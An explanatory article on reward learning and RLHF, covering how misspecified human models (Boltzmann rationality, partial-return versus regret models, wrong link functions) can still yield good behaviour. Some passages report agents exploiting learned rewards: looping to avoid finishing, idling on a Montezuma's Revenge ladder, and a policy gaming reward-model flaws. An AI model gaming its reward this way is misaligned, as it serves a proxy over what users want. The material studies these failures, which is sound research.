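# When wrong models of people still produce good AI behaviour, and whether that lasts as systems scale

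## What does it mean for a wrong model of a person to succeed by accident?

Reward learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system uses a person's behaviour or judgments to estimate what they want, then acts on the estimate. Engineers use it when nobody can write the goal down. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) give the example of a robot that has to scramble an egg. A good result is easy to recognise but very hard to define in terms of the robot's sensor readings.

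Every such system needs a human model, meaning an assumption about how a person's goals produce the choices, demonstrations or ratings that the system receives. People are more complicated than any human model now in use, so the assumption is always partly false, but many of the systems still behave well. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe what they take to be the largest published application, which estimated travellers' route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 per cent. The method assumes that travellers maximise an expected reward, with some noise. It improved the recommendations even though real travellers also follow habits and misjudge traffic.

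### Rewards, policies and values

The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process. An agent in state *s* takes an action *a*, and the world moves to a new state with a probability that depends only on *s* and *a*. A reward function R(s, a) gives each step a number for how much the person wants it. A policy is a rule for what the agent does in each state, possibly with some randomness. The return of a course of action is the sum of its rewards. Most work multiplies later rewards by a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, for each step of delay. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third of the same reward now. An agent with γ near 0 is called myopic because it gives almost no weight to later rewards.

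One more quantity does most of the work in what follows. Q(s, a) is the value of taking action *a* in state *s* and acting as well as possible from then on:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ × (the expected value of the best action in the next state).

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from demonstrations, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and looks for a policy with a high return. Ng and Russell introduced the problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) and assumed that the demonstrator acts optimally. Even under that strong assumption, a large set of reward functions fits any given behaviour. For example, a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal. Ng and Russell chose among the candidates with a heuristic that favours rewards under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by as much as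 possible.

### Two formulas for human choice

Strict optimality is a brittle thing to assume of anyone, since it gives a single slip a probability of zero. The standard repair is Boltzmann rationality, on which people choose better actions exponentially more often than worse ones:

P(a | s) ∝ exp(β Q(s, a)).

The number β, often called the rationality parameter, sets how reliably the person chooses better actions. At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and when β is large they almost always pick the best action. Raising an action's Q by one unit multiplies the odds of choosing it over any other action by e^β.

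Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, applied the exponential rule to whole routes instead of single actions, so that a route's probability depends on its total reward. If two of three equally good routes share their first turn, the per-action formula gives those two a probability of 25 per cent each and the third 50 per cent, while the whole-route version gives each a third. The researchers tested both on 100,000 miles of driving by 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers. Their model's most likely route shared 79 per cent of its distance with the route the driver took, against 77 per cent for the per-action formula and 72 per cent for a model that predicted the fastest route.

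When a person compares just two things, Boltzmann rationality turns into the Bradley-Terry model:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β (r(A) − r(B)))).

Here r is the score of each option. Chess ratings use the same idea: the difference between two players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) show in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the exponential formula behind this family of models follows exactly if a person perceives each option's value with a random error drawn from a Gumbel distribution and picks whichever option looks best.

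Christiano and his colleagues built their method on this model. Raters watched pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, and said which they preferred. A network learned to assign rewards so that each clip's total predicted the raters' answers, and the researchers trained a policy to maximise those rewards. This method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which developers later applied to language models, and the network is its reward model. On a set of simulated robotics tasks, policies trained with 700 human comparisons nearly matched policies that had access to the true reward. The researchers thought the formula needed correcting, because it makes the chance of error fall towards zero as one clip becomes much better than the other, while real raters still make mistakes. They therefore added a 10 per cent chance that the rater answers at random. They also left out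 discounting, which amounts to assuming that raters do not care when in a clip something happens.

The assistance game is a more ambitious framework. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues defined it in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) as a game between a human and a robot who receive the same reward. The reward function has a parameter θ that only the human sees. Both players know the robot's initial probability distribution over θ, and the robot learns more about θ by watching what the human does. The robot still needs a model of the human to infer anything from those actions. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) uses nearly the same definition, except that the players take turns. Earlier studies worked with around ten possible goals or fewer, while *AssistanceZero* (2025) has an environment with about 10^400 possible goals.

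### What the formulas get wrong about people

Both formulas allow only for random mistakes that become rarer the worse they are, so the best option is always the most likely choice. But human mistakes are often systematic. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, use a famous example from psychology. People read a description of Linda, a bright and outspoken woman who cares about social justice, and then say whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller active in the feminist movement. Most pick the second, which cannot be more probable than the first. If raters answer this way, a learner using Bradley-Terry has to score the wrong answer higher, whatever the value of β. Horter and colleagues note that in practice β is still usually fixed at one value for all raters and comparisons.

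In a 2017 essay, Steinhardt and Evans described misspecification as a problem for inverse reinforcement learning. A model of a person is misspecified when no setting of its parameters describes the person accurately. In one of their examples, someone who wants a drink walks to a café without knowing it has closed. A learner that assumes the person has full knowledge will wrongly infer that they like walking.

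Steinhardt and Evans also consider a case of myopia. Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task that takes 1 unit of effort, and she leaves it to the last day. They ran IRL on her choices, assuming she is optimal apart from noise. After she had waited six days, the model assigned a very high probability to finishing being worth less to her than the effort. When she did finish, its estimate jumped back to roughly where it had started, because it now attributed her behaviour over all nine days to noise. A second model allowed for hyperbolic discounting, the human habit of giving extra weight to whatever is immediate, and it never assigned a high probability to finishing being worth less to her than the effort.

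Kaufmann and colleagues review evidence that tired or bored raters answer less reliably, so β drifts during a session. They also cite psychological research in which people form their preferences partly while answering, which leaves no fixed score for the formula to recover. A similar problem arises when people are still finding out what they like. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that Boltzmann rationality describes an inability to optimise a known reward, not learning or exploration. Someone comparing two clips may also be judging how good the decisions were instead of adding up rewards.

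Teaching differs from the other cases because the person departs from the formula for good reasons. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a person makes two items, in any mix of paperclips and staples, and then a robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.55 to her and a staple 0.45. If she acts as though the robot did not exist, she makes two paperclips, worth 1.1. The robot infers that she strongly prefers paperclips and makes 90 more, worth 49.5, for a total of 50.6. If she instead makes one of each, she gives up 0.1 on her own items, but the robot makes 50 of each and the total is 51. So a sensible person will break the assumption that she is demonstrating her own best behaviour. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that designers should expect users to do so.

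Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, say that all current models of how human preferences relate to human behaviour, including optimality and Boltzmann rationality, are misspecified because the true relation is much more complex.

### Success by accident

Suppose the office-supplies robot assumes that the person is acting in isolation. Making one of each is then optimal only for someone exactly indifferent between paperclips and staples, so the robot infers a value of 0.5 for each. That inference is false, but the robot then makes 50 of each, which is the best thing it could have done for her.

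A wrong model of a person succeeds by accident when a system behaves well even though the assumption meant to justify its behaviour is false. There is usually a structural reason for the success, different from the official one, so it is not pure luck. Navigators, for example, can steer by treating the sky as a sphere of stars turning about the earth, and they reach port because the true account gives the same angles. Whether the success lasts depends on how long the structural reason holds.

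The taxi study is a clear example. Ziebart and colleagues described each route by features, such as miles of motorway and number of left turns, and assumed that a route's reward was a weighted sum of them. Fitting their model makes the learner's average amount of each feature match the drivers'. If the amounts match, the weighted sums match too, whatever weights the drivers actually used, so the learner does as well as the drivers by the drivers' own standards. This argument requires that the reward be a weighted sum of the listed features and that the fit be good. It holds even if drivers don't choose routes with exponential probabilities and the learned weights are wrong. It doesn't guarantee that the learner will do better than the drivers, whose own choices include mistakes.

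### Three yardsticks for good behaviour

"Behaves well" can mean at least three things, and much of the disagreement over whether models of people need to be accurate comes from confusing these meanings.

The weakest standard of success is training behaviour, which a system meets if it acts well in the setting its data came from. A stricter standard is transfer, which requires the learned reward to still produce good behaviour when a policy optimises it in a new setting, with different dynamics, prices or starting points. The strictest is fidelity, which requires the reward to match what the person wants, including how much more they want one thing than another, except for differences that could never affect a decision.

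The reason to learn a reward is to use it in new environments. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, observe that a designer who knew the system would only ever face its training environment could simply copy the human's policy. They also note that some environments amplify small differences between the learned reward and the true one. Nobody can therefore guarantee good performance in a new environment without knowing what it is, though theorems establish which errors in the human model do limited harm to the learned reward itself.

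Accurate predictions of training behaviour are weak evidence that a model will transfer to new situations. Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who spends 99 days on a boring task to reach an important goal on day 100. A learner that thinks the person enjoys boring tasks predicts correctly 99 per cent of the time. But if someone offers the person a shortcut to the goal, the learner will wrongly expect them to turn it down.

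New situations can arise even within the same environment. When Christiano and colleagues gathered comparisons only at the start of training, the policy kept changing and reached situations those comparisons had not covered. In the video game Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and it repeated the same volley indefinitely. Collecting new comparisons throughout training prevented this.

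The gap between transfer and fidelity is harder to see, but Steinhardt and Evans give an example of it too. Bob is a long-term smoker who would go on smoking even if a perfectly effective treatment existed. A reward function on which Bob values smoking predicts his behaviour accurately across a wide range of imagined situations. That does not mean he values smoking, and an assistant that offered him cigarettes at odd moments would serve him badly. Even unlimited data from more situations would not help a standard IRL algorithm, because the false theory would still predict his behaviour correctly. People can distinguish valuing smoking from being addicted to it using what they know about addiction, but nobody has a good way of writing that knowledge into a human model.

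### A cup of tea

The three yardsticks can give different results, as a simple example shows. A person values tea 1 unit above coffee and chooses between them by the Boltzmann formula with β = 2, so she picks tea with probability 1 / (1 + e^−2), or about 88 per cent of the time. A learner watches enough of her choices to know that figure precisely, but wrongly assumes β = 1. For her to pick tea 88 per cent of the time, β times the difference in value must equal 2, so the learner infers that she values tea 2 units above coffee.

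When she asks for a drink, the AI correctly brings tea. Its model also reproduces her choices exactly, but the model is still misspecified. If β were 1, as the model assumes, her true preference gap of 1 would lead her to pick tea only 73 per cent of the time, less often than she does.

Now suppose that one day tea costs 1.5 units more than coffee, and that a designer has told the learner this. The learner calculates that tea is still better by 0.5, so it buys tea, spending an extra 1.5 on something worth only 1 more to her. An assumed β that is too high causes the opposite mistake.

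| Assumed β | Inferred gap | Serves tea at equal prices? | Extra costs at which it decides wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | Yes | Between 1 and 2: buys tea when it should not |
| 2 (true) | 1 | Yes | None |
| 4 | 0.5 | Yes | Between 0.5 and 1: refuses tea when it should buy |

All three learners behave correctly in training, but the two with a false β fail on fidelity. Transfer depends on the prices they encounter. The learner that assumes β = 1 decides correctly whenever the extra cost is below 1 or above 2, so someone could test it in a hundred cafés where tea and coffee cost about the same and find no mistakes.

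The harm also depends on where the cost came from. If the learner had inferred the cost from her choices, using the same false β, it would have doubled the cost as well, to 3, and correctly declined to pay, because doubling every value changes no decision. Decisions can go wrong when the learner compares a learned value with one from another source, such as a price in money, a safety penalty set by an engineer, or a reward learned from a second person who is more or less reliable than the first. The learner can't detect the error from her choices alone, since they determine only the product of β and the gap. Kaufmann and colleagues point out that, in real systems, estimating β requires a calibration task whose true reward is already known, which is unavailable for most tasks.

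The effect of scaling up such a learner depends on what grows. More data of the same kind narrows its estimate around 2, so it becomes more confident in the wrong number. Stronger optimisation widens its choice of actions. Its error can do no harm when it only picks between two cups on a tray, but if it can order tea from anywhere, it has many more chances to pay 1.5 for something worth 1. Longer tasks let the losses build up, with half a unit a day coming to more than 180 units over a year. They also make the mistake harder to catch. As Steinhardt and Evans argued from the example of the 99 boring days, the further off a goal is, the less predictive accuracy a learner may lose by being badly wrong about it.

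## Why does learning from comparisons work if people judge decisions rather than outcomes?

In the tea example, the learner knew what the person was comparing and was wrong only about how reliably she chose. Learning from comparisons may rest on a bigger mistake, about what people compare. Christiano and his colleagues assumed that a rater who compares two clips adds up the reward in each, and nearly all later work on RLHF has assumed the same. But people who watch two seconds of a game are likely to notice who is playing well, and someone can play well for two seconds without scoring.

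In *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) studied a learner that assumes raters add up rewards when they are judging decisions. They found that it learns a quantity other than the reward, but one that leads to the same behaviour as the true reward if learned exactly. With small errors, the agent may refuse to finish its task or hurry to end it.

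### Two ways to judge a clip

The usual assumption is the partial return model. The partial return of a clip is the sum of the rewards inside it, and the model is the Bradley-Terry formula with that sum as the score:

P(A preferred to B) = logistic(return(A) − return(B)), where logistic(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)).

The alternative is the regret model. Write V\*(s) for the best return an agent can expect from state *s* onwards, and Q\*(s, a) for the value of taking action *a* there, both under the true reward. The regret of a step is V\*(s) − Q\*(s, a), which is how much the agent gives up by taking that action instead of the best one. The regret of a clip is the sum over its steps, and raters tend to prefer the clip with less of it:

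P(A preferred to B) = logistic(regret(B) − regret(A)).

If chance plays no part in the task, most of the terms in the sum cancel, which leaves

regret(clip) = V\*(first state) − (partial return + V\*(last state)).

So a rater who follows the regret model cares about where a clip starts and ends as well as what happens in between.

Knox and his colleagues illustrate the difference with an agent on a grid that loses 1 point for every step until it reaches a goal. In one clip the agent takes two steps towards the goal, and in the other it takes two steps away. Both clips have a partial return of −2, so the partial return model predicts that raters will choose between them at random. The first clip has a regret of 0, while the second has a regret of 4 because the agent wasted two steps and needs two more to get back to where it was. The regret model therefore predicts that raters will pick the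 first clip about 98 per cent of the time.

The same group, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, had proposed the regret model a year earlier in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022). The paper describes a car speeding towards a brick wall that it has not yet hit, and another car that swerves away from a wall and only scrapes it. The partial return model favours the first car because it has lost no points so far, but most people would favour the second.

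They also collected data from 50 people, who learned to play a delivery game on a ten-by-ten grid and then made 1,812 comparisons between pairs of clips. Reaching the destination earned 50 points, hitting a sheep lost 50, and each move usually cost a point or two. The researchers scored each model's predictions of people's answers with a loss, where lower is better and random guessing scores 0.69. The partial-return model scored 0.62 and the regret model scored 0.57, which means they assigned people's actual answers probabilities of about 54 and 57 per cent respectively, as a geometric average. Among pairs with the same gap in partial return, people still tended to choose the clip that improved the van's position more.

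So the regret model describes these raters better, although neither model predicts them very well. This evidence also comes from only one small game, and the researchers had taught the players exactly what everything was worth. But there is other evidence that people look ahead. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, point out that some of the reward functions in Christiano's original experiments gave credit for rewards the agent had yet to receive.

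The partial return model nevertheless produced good policies from the delivery data. With a few hundred comparisons or more, both models always led to nearly optimal play. The regret model's main advantage was that it did so more often with fewer comparisons. However, the partial return model did worse than moving at random without a second batch of comparisons, which the researchers had gathered specifically to improve its results.

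### Why the mistake is mild

The two models have the same mathematical form. Each gives every step a number, adds up the numbers in each clip and puts the difference through the logistic function. A reward model learns whichever numbers best predict the raters' answers, and nothing in the training determines what those numbers mean. If raters count rewards, it learns the reward. If they judge by regret, it learns the optimal advantage,

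A\*(s, a) = Q\*(s, a) − V\*(s),

which is the regret of a step with the sign reversed. An engineer who believes in partial return will call this a reward and train a policy to maximise its sum.

Knox and colleagues show why the policy still comes out right. By definition, the best action in any state has an advantage of 0 and every worse action has a negative one. An agent that receives A\* as its reward can therefore never earn more than 0 on a step, but it can always earn 0 by choosing the best action. This makes 0 the best return available from every state, so the future adds nothing to the value of an action:

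Q(s, a) = A\*(s, a) + γ × 0 = A\*(s, a).

The action with the highest value under the mistaken reward is therefore the one with the highest advantage, which is also the best action under the true reward, so the optimal policies are exactly the same. The discount factor also no longer matters, because it only multiplies 0.

Mistaking the advantage for a reward can even speed up training. On the grid, the true reward is −1 for a step in any direction, so an agent has to reach the goal by chance before it can learn which way to go. The advantage is 0 for a step towards the goal and −2 for a step away, so the agent gets useful information from its first move. Researchers call a reward like this "shaped", and this kind of shaping is known to leave the optimal policies unchanged. In 100 gridworlds, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm learned faster from the approximate advantage than from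 the true reward, and faster still from the exact advantage.

By the previous section's criteria, this succeeds in training behaviour but not in transfer. An advantage depends on the layout of the world as well as on what the person wants. Suppose an agent in the second cell of a ten-cell corridor has learned that the exit is past the right-hand end, and then a second exit opens past the left-hand end. The true reward, −1 per step, would send the agent left. The learned reward is still −2 for each step left and 0 for each step right, so the agent walks right, to the far exit. Marklund and Van Roy prove a general version of the positive result, that advantages rank policies correctly in the environment they were calculated for.

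### A bias about when to stop

The argument above needs the best action in every state to score exactly 0, and comparisons can't guarantee that. If a learner adds the same constant to the score of every step, the totals for two clips of equal length rise by the same amount, so the predicted preference stays the same. The constant is harmless if every attempt at a task lasts equally long, but it can change which policy is best if the agent can decide when to stop. In the 2022 paper, Knox and colleagues describe a grid where each step should score −1. Adding 2 to every reward makes each step score +1, and the best policy is then to avoid the goal forever.

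To see how this depends on the length of the task, suppose an agent can either finish or take a one-step loop back to the same place. The true advantages are 0 for finishing and −1.9 for looping, but the learner overestimates both by 2, so it gives finishing a reward of 2 and looping a reward of 0.1. The gap between them is still 1.9, so the estimates fit the raters' comparisons perfectly.

An agent that treats these numbers as rewards earns 2 by finishing at once. With a limit of 10 steps, looping until the limit earns only 1. With a limit of 20 steps, it earns the same as finishing at once, and with a limit of 1,000 steps it earns 100. An engineer who compared these two strategies in short trials would see nothing wrong. If the agent can choose when to finish, it does best by looping until the last step and then finishing, so the first symptom may be delay.

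Whether looping is worth more than finishing also depends on the discount factor. Looping forever is worth 0.1 / (1 − γ), which is 1 when γ is 0.9 and 10 when γ is 0.99, while finishing immediately is worth 2. An agent that ignores the future and takes the highest-scoring action in each state finishes immediately, whatever the time limit, because 2 is more than 0.1. Knox and colleagues argue that this is the proper way to use a learned advantage, since it needs no further reinforcement learning.

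They tested how much the error matters in simulations where artificial raters followed the regret model. They first adjusted the scores in each state of 90 small gridworlds so that the best action scored exactly 0. Using the adjusted scores as a reward then worked just as well as picking the highest-scoring action. But they don't recommend the adjustment in practice, because it could change which policies are optimal if raters do count rewards.

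A gentler fix is to let clips continue past the end of the task with extra steps that give no reward. Researchers call this final state an absorbing state because the agent cannot leave it. Comparisons that include these steps give the learner a fixed reference point for scoring everything else. Across 30 gridworlds, agents that used the learned scores as a reward performed poorly without the extra steps and much better with them. The extra steps also moved the best score in each state closer to 0, but not all the way.

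The team then looked at what happened when the best scores were not 0. They predicted the agent's behaviour from loops, which are paths that start and end in the same state. If at least one loop has a positive total under the learned reward, the agent can keep repeating it for more reward and will never finish. If every loop has a negative total, the agent will finish, even in a world where carrying on is better. They ran 1,080 simulations, varying the world, the number of comparisons, the length of the clips and whether the raters made random errors. In 1,005 simulations, treating the advantage as a reward made no difference to performance. In 73 of the other 75, the loop rule correctly predicted whether doing so would help or hurt, and in the remaining two both methods did nearly as well as possible.

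This makes the mistake look mild on average, but the worlds had at most ten cells and the raters' choices followed the regret model. In a small world, a designer could also use the loop rule as a warning by checking the learned reward for profitable loops before letting the agent act. But nobody has worked out what determines whether the best loop is positive or negative, and the researchers warn designers against relying on the rule.

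### When the learner rewards promising situations

The result also depends on what raters are judging. Marklund and Van Roy think that people add up the rewards in a clip and then add their own estimate of what will follow, a total they call the bootstrapped return. This predicts the same choices as regret if both clips start in the same state, chance plays no part, and the rater's estimates are correct. The two models predict different choices when the rater has false beliefs.

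In one of Marklund and Van Roy's examples, a person wants a robot to reach some treasure quickly and wrongly believes that the grid wraps round, so that a robot leaving on the left reappears on the right. She therefore prefers clips in which it heads for the left edge. A learner that knows the real layout and assumes she judges clips by regret will conclude that she values the left edge for itself. Their method estimates the reward and the rater's expectations separately, so it can treat her false belief as part of her expectations. In a simulation, it recovered the same reward from two raters who shared a goal but disagreed about whether the grid wrapped round. It needed about 15,000 comparisons to reduce the typical error to a tenth of the reward's range, on a grid of only 25 cells.

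Things can go much worse if the learner mistakes the value of a situation for its reward. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows that this can happen when raters judge by bootstrapped return, but the learner assumes they judge by partial return and assigns rewards to states alone. From comparisons of single steps with the same starting point, the learner then learns V\*, up to a constant. An advantage measures how a step changes the agent's prospects, so an agent rewarded by advantage gains nothing by going forwards and then back. If the learner uses V\* as the reward instead, the agent receives reward for every moment it spends in a promising position.

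Their central example is a task with three states; the numbers here are illustrative. The agent starts in an ordinary state with no reward, where each attempt to leave has a 1 per cent chance of success. It then passes through an unpleasant state with a reward of -1, reaches a goal with a reward of 100 and starts again. An agent that always tries to move on earns about 0.97 per step. But the learned reward could be correct except for giving the unpleasant state a reward of 5, because that state leads to the goal. Moving on would then appear to earn about 1.03 per step and staying in the unpleasant state would appear to earn 5, so the agent would stay there. It would actually lose 1 on every step, which is the worst possible result.

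Something similar happened in 2018, when Ibarz and colleagues trained agents to play Atari games using reward functions learned from people. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent had to cross a ladder to get a key. Marklund and colleagues report that it stayed at the top rung indefinitely, because the learned reward function rewarded it for being close to success.

### Changing the learner or the raters

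If raters do judge by regret, the learner can stop pretending that they don't. Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, use a version of reinforcement learning that rewards the agent for keeping some randomness in its choices. In that setting, the advantage of an action is proportional to the logarithm of the probability that the best policy gives it:

A\*(s, a) = α log π\*(a | s), where α sets how much the randomness is worth.

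They substitute this into the regret formula and fit the policy directly to people's comparisons, with no reward function and no reinforcement learning. This also removes the unknown constant, because the probabilities of all the actions in a state must add up to 1. On simulated robot tasks, the method matched one based on reinforcement learning while running 1.6 times faster, and with denser comparisons it did better on five of six tasks. *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025) builds on this method. However, the method produces only a policy for one environment, with no reward function to reuse in another.

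The other option is to change how raters judge. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) tested this in the delivery game. Showing raters each clip's regret or partial return, or teaching them to calculate it, moved their choices towards the matching model. Rewording the question had a significant effect only in some cases. Training raters to use regret led to better learned rewards, but training them to use partial return led to comparatively poor ones, even when the learner assumed partial return.

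In a new game, people who had learned to use partial return kept using it, but people who had learned regret showed no significant shift towards it. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that the regret group was tired, since regret is harder to calculate and this group reported more trouble concentrating. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to make the human model accurate by training people to fit it, because regret describes people better than partial return does but is harder to teach.

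### Chatbots that treat each reply as a separate task

Developers of chatbots such as ChatGPT, DeepMind's Sparrow and Meta's Llama 2 trained reward models on comparisons between single replies. They then trained each chatbot to maximise the score of its next reply as if the conversation ended there, which means setting the discount factor to 0. Knox and colleagues call this an unexplained decision. Conversations continue, and rewards are supposed to be added up over a whole task. The comparisons can't help choose a discount factor either, because a single reply has no later rewards to discount.

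The regret model justifies choosing the highest-scoring reply at every turn. If someone asks a vague question, a rater may prefer a reply that asks what they mean over one that guesses. The clarifying question hasn't helped the user yet, so the rater must be thinking about where the conversation will go. If the reward model has learned an advantage, its score already accounts for those later turns, so choosing the highest-scoring reply each time is the best policy for the whole conversation. Developers could keep the same code and would only need to change their explanation of it. On this account, the training works by accident, because raters consider the long-term effects that the official model leaves out.

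A discount factor of 0 also protects against the loop problem, because the chatbot never adds up scores from different turns. But Knox and colleagues did not test this reinterpretation on a language model. It also assumes that raters can tell which replies will turn out well.

They warn against concluding that the partial return model is safe to trust. Even with the extra steps after the end of a task, they write, the mistake often creates an arbitrary bias towards stopping or carrying on, and RLHF was the main method for making language models safe at the time. The danger is greatest if developers start adding up scores from single replies over long conversations, because a chatbot that gets a small positive score for every turn would be rewarded for keeping the user talking.

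Jiang, Samanta and colleagues (2025), in *Iterative Policy Optimization*, prove that training one turn at a time improves a whole conversation if each reply is scored by its expected long-run return under the current policy. They estimate this return from the results of complete conversations, retrain the policy, collect new conversations and repeat. In any given state, ranking replies by long-run return is the same as ranking them by advantage, so their method meets by design the condition that Knox and colleagues think RLHF meets by accident.

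Jiang and colleagues compared training on long-run scores with training on only the immediate reward of each turn, in six negotiation games between language models. The long-run scores did better in five. In a game about dividing up books, hats and balls, they gave an average discounted return of 0.70, against 0.58 for the immediate rewards. In a game about sharing camping supplies, the returns were almost the same, at 0.45 and 0.46. So training one turn at a time can lead to much lower returns when the score leaves out the future, although in some tasks it makes little difference.

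Developers can also train on whole conversations without rewarding length. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026), the reward for a conversation is the average of the reward model's scores for each reply. In the loop example, averaging would make finishing worth 2 and looping worth 0.1 at any length, so the agent would finish. But averaging does not fix other flaws in the reward model, and the policy in the paper still learned to exploit them with several of the same tricks as in single-turn training, such as asking many questions at once.

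Comparisons of whole conversations might give developers better information, but they are still uncommon. *MUSIC* (2025), which presents a method for training reward models on longer conversations, reports that most examples in widely used datasets compare either single-turn conversations or conversations that differ only in the last turn. Training on these datasets therefore provides few examples of an early reply making the rest of a conversation better or worse.

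## Why can the wrong formula for human choice still rank options correctly?

Knowing what raters compare is not enough to learn from them. Even if every response has a single true score, the learner has to assume how a difference between two scores turns into a choice. Statisticians call this assumption the link function. It is a curve F that takes a difference in score and returns the probability that a person picks the first option:

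P(A preferred to B) = F(score of A − score of B).

In the Bradley-Terry model, F is the logistic curve, which fits raters whose errors follow a Gumbel distribution. If the errors are normally distributed, F is the cumulative normal curve. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) traces that version to a model the psychologist Thurstone proposed in 1927.

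Real raters may follow neither. The table gives the chance that a rater picks the better response under four possible links, including one where raters answer at random 10 per cent of the time, as Christiano and his colleagues assumed.

| Link | Gap of 1 | Gap of 2 | Gap of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic (Bradley-Terry) | 73% | 88% | 95% |
| Normal | 84% | 98% | 99.9% |
| Logistic, with 10% random answers | 71% | 84% | 91% |
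| Nearly flat for small gaps | 56% | 94% | 99.9% |

The four curves differ a good deal in how large a gap is needed for the better response to win a given majority of the time. But on all of them, it wins more than half the time, and it wins more often as the gap grows.

### When order is enough

Many uses of a reward model need only the order of the scores. In best-of-N sampling, for example, a language model writes N responses, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score. Cubing every score would not change which response the user gets.

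Suppose responses A, B and C are truly worth 3, 1 and 0, raters' choices follow the normal curve, and each pair comes up equally often. A learner that assumes the logistic curve will settle on scores of about 5.6, 1.7 and 0. These scores rank the responses correctly, but they can't match the raters' choices exactly, however much data the learner gets. The spacing is also slightly wrong, with the gap between A and B 2.3 times the gap between B and C instead of twice.

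The order survives because fitting Bradley-Terry sets the scores so that each response's predicted number of wins equals its actual number, so a response with more wins gets a higher score. Under any rising curve, a better response does better against every opponent and therefore collects more wins. This holds for any number of responses, as long as every pair is compared equally often, the same curve applies throughout, and each response has its own freely adjustable score.

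Sun and colleagues propose making the correct order the goal of reward learning. They call a learned reward order-consistent if it ranks every two responses the same way as the true reward, meaning it is a strictly increasing function of the true reward. Their main assumption about raters, much weaker than Bradley-Terry, is that the chance of picking the better response rises with the gap in true reward and never falls below a half. This assumption rules out systematic mistakes like the one about Linda the bank teller.

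Sun and colleagues then prove that a model which agrees with nearly all of the raters' labels must also agree with most of the true order. But the theorem only applies to models that agree with more than 85 per cent of labels. In an example with normally distributed response quality, they calculate that raters would label between 67 and 84 per cent of pairs correctly, depending on their skill and on how much the responses vary. No model can predict fresh labels from such raters more often than the labels are right, so none could meet the theorem's condition. Even at 99 per cent agreement, the theorem can guarantee the right order for no more than 60 per cent of pairs. The argument from counting wins gives a stronger reason for optimism, but it needs far more comparisons than developers of reward models usually have.

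### An older result from statistics

On Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare language models, 130 models had taken part in more than 1.7 million comparisons, an average of over 26,000 per model. In a typical dataset for training a reward model, each response appears in only one comparison, so counting wins is useless and the reward model has to predict scores from features of the responses. In the simplest version, the score is a weighted sum of these features, and fitting Bradley-Terry is ordinary logistic regression on the difference between the two responses' features.

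Economists and statisticians studied the effect of a wrong link on this kind of regression long before RLHF. *Sufficient Conditions for the Consistency of Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (Ruud, 1983) gives conditions under which a discrete choice model with the wrong noise distribution still finds the right coefficients, apart from a common scaling factor. *Omitted Variables and Misspecified Disturbances in the Logit Model* (Cramer, 2005) quotes Ruud's admission that the assumption behind this result is "too restrictive to be generally applicable".

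Li and Duan (1989), in *Regression Analysis Under Link Violation*, proved a more general version. Let *x* be the difference in features between two responses, and suppose that raters' choices depend on *x* only through a weighted sum w·x, which is the true gap in score. The link can be any curve at all. The fitted weights will still be a multiple of w, given enough data, under three conditions:

1. The loss that the learner minimises is convex in the predicted gap, as the Bradley-Terry loss is.
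2. The expected loss has a proper minimum.
3. For any other weights v, the average of v·x among pairs with the same true gap is a linear function of that gap.

The proof compares any candidate weights v with a multiple of the true weights w. Raters treat all pairs with the same true gap alike, so variation in v·x among those pairs doesn't help predict their choices. Because the loss is convex, replacing v·x with its average over those pairs can't increase the expected loss. By the third condition, that average is a constant plus a multiple of w·x. So for any v, some multiple of w does at least as well, and the best fit is a multiple of w. If the true link is a rising curve, that multiple is positive and the learner ranks all responses correctly, including ones it has never seen.

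Scholz and Bürkner (2023) point out in *Posterior Accuracy and Calibration Under Misspecification in Bayesian Generalized Linear Models* that the size of the multiple remains unknown. The tea example has the same problem.

Cramer tested logistic regression with the wrong noise in simulations with two normally distributed features, each with a true coefficient of 1. The average estimate was 1.005 with the correct logistic noise, 0.956 with normal noise, and 0.835 in an extreme case where the noise took only two values. Both coefficients shrank almost equally, as the theorem predicts, but the two features were interchangeable in this set-up, so this would have happened even if the theorem were false. The average effect of a feature on the probability of choice is more informative, and it hardly changed, falling from 0.128 to 0.121 in the worst case.

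Battey and Reid (2024), in *On the Role of Parametrization in Models with a Misspecified Nuisance Component*, look for the general pattern behind such results. In one example, one twin in each pair receives a treatment, and researchers want to know how much it speeds up recovery. Each pair has its own underlying recovery rate, and the researchers assume the wrong distribution for those rates. The estimated effect is still right if the model multiplies the treated twin's rate by the effect and divides the other twin's rate by it, because errors about the underlying rates then don't bias the estimate, whereas assuming the wrong β can bias what a learner estimates.

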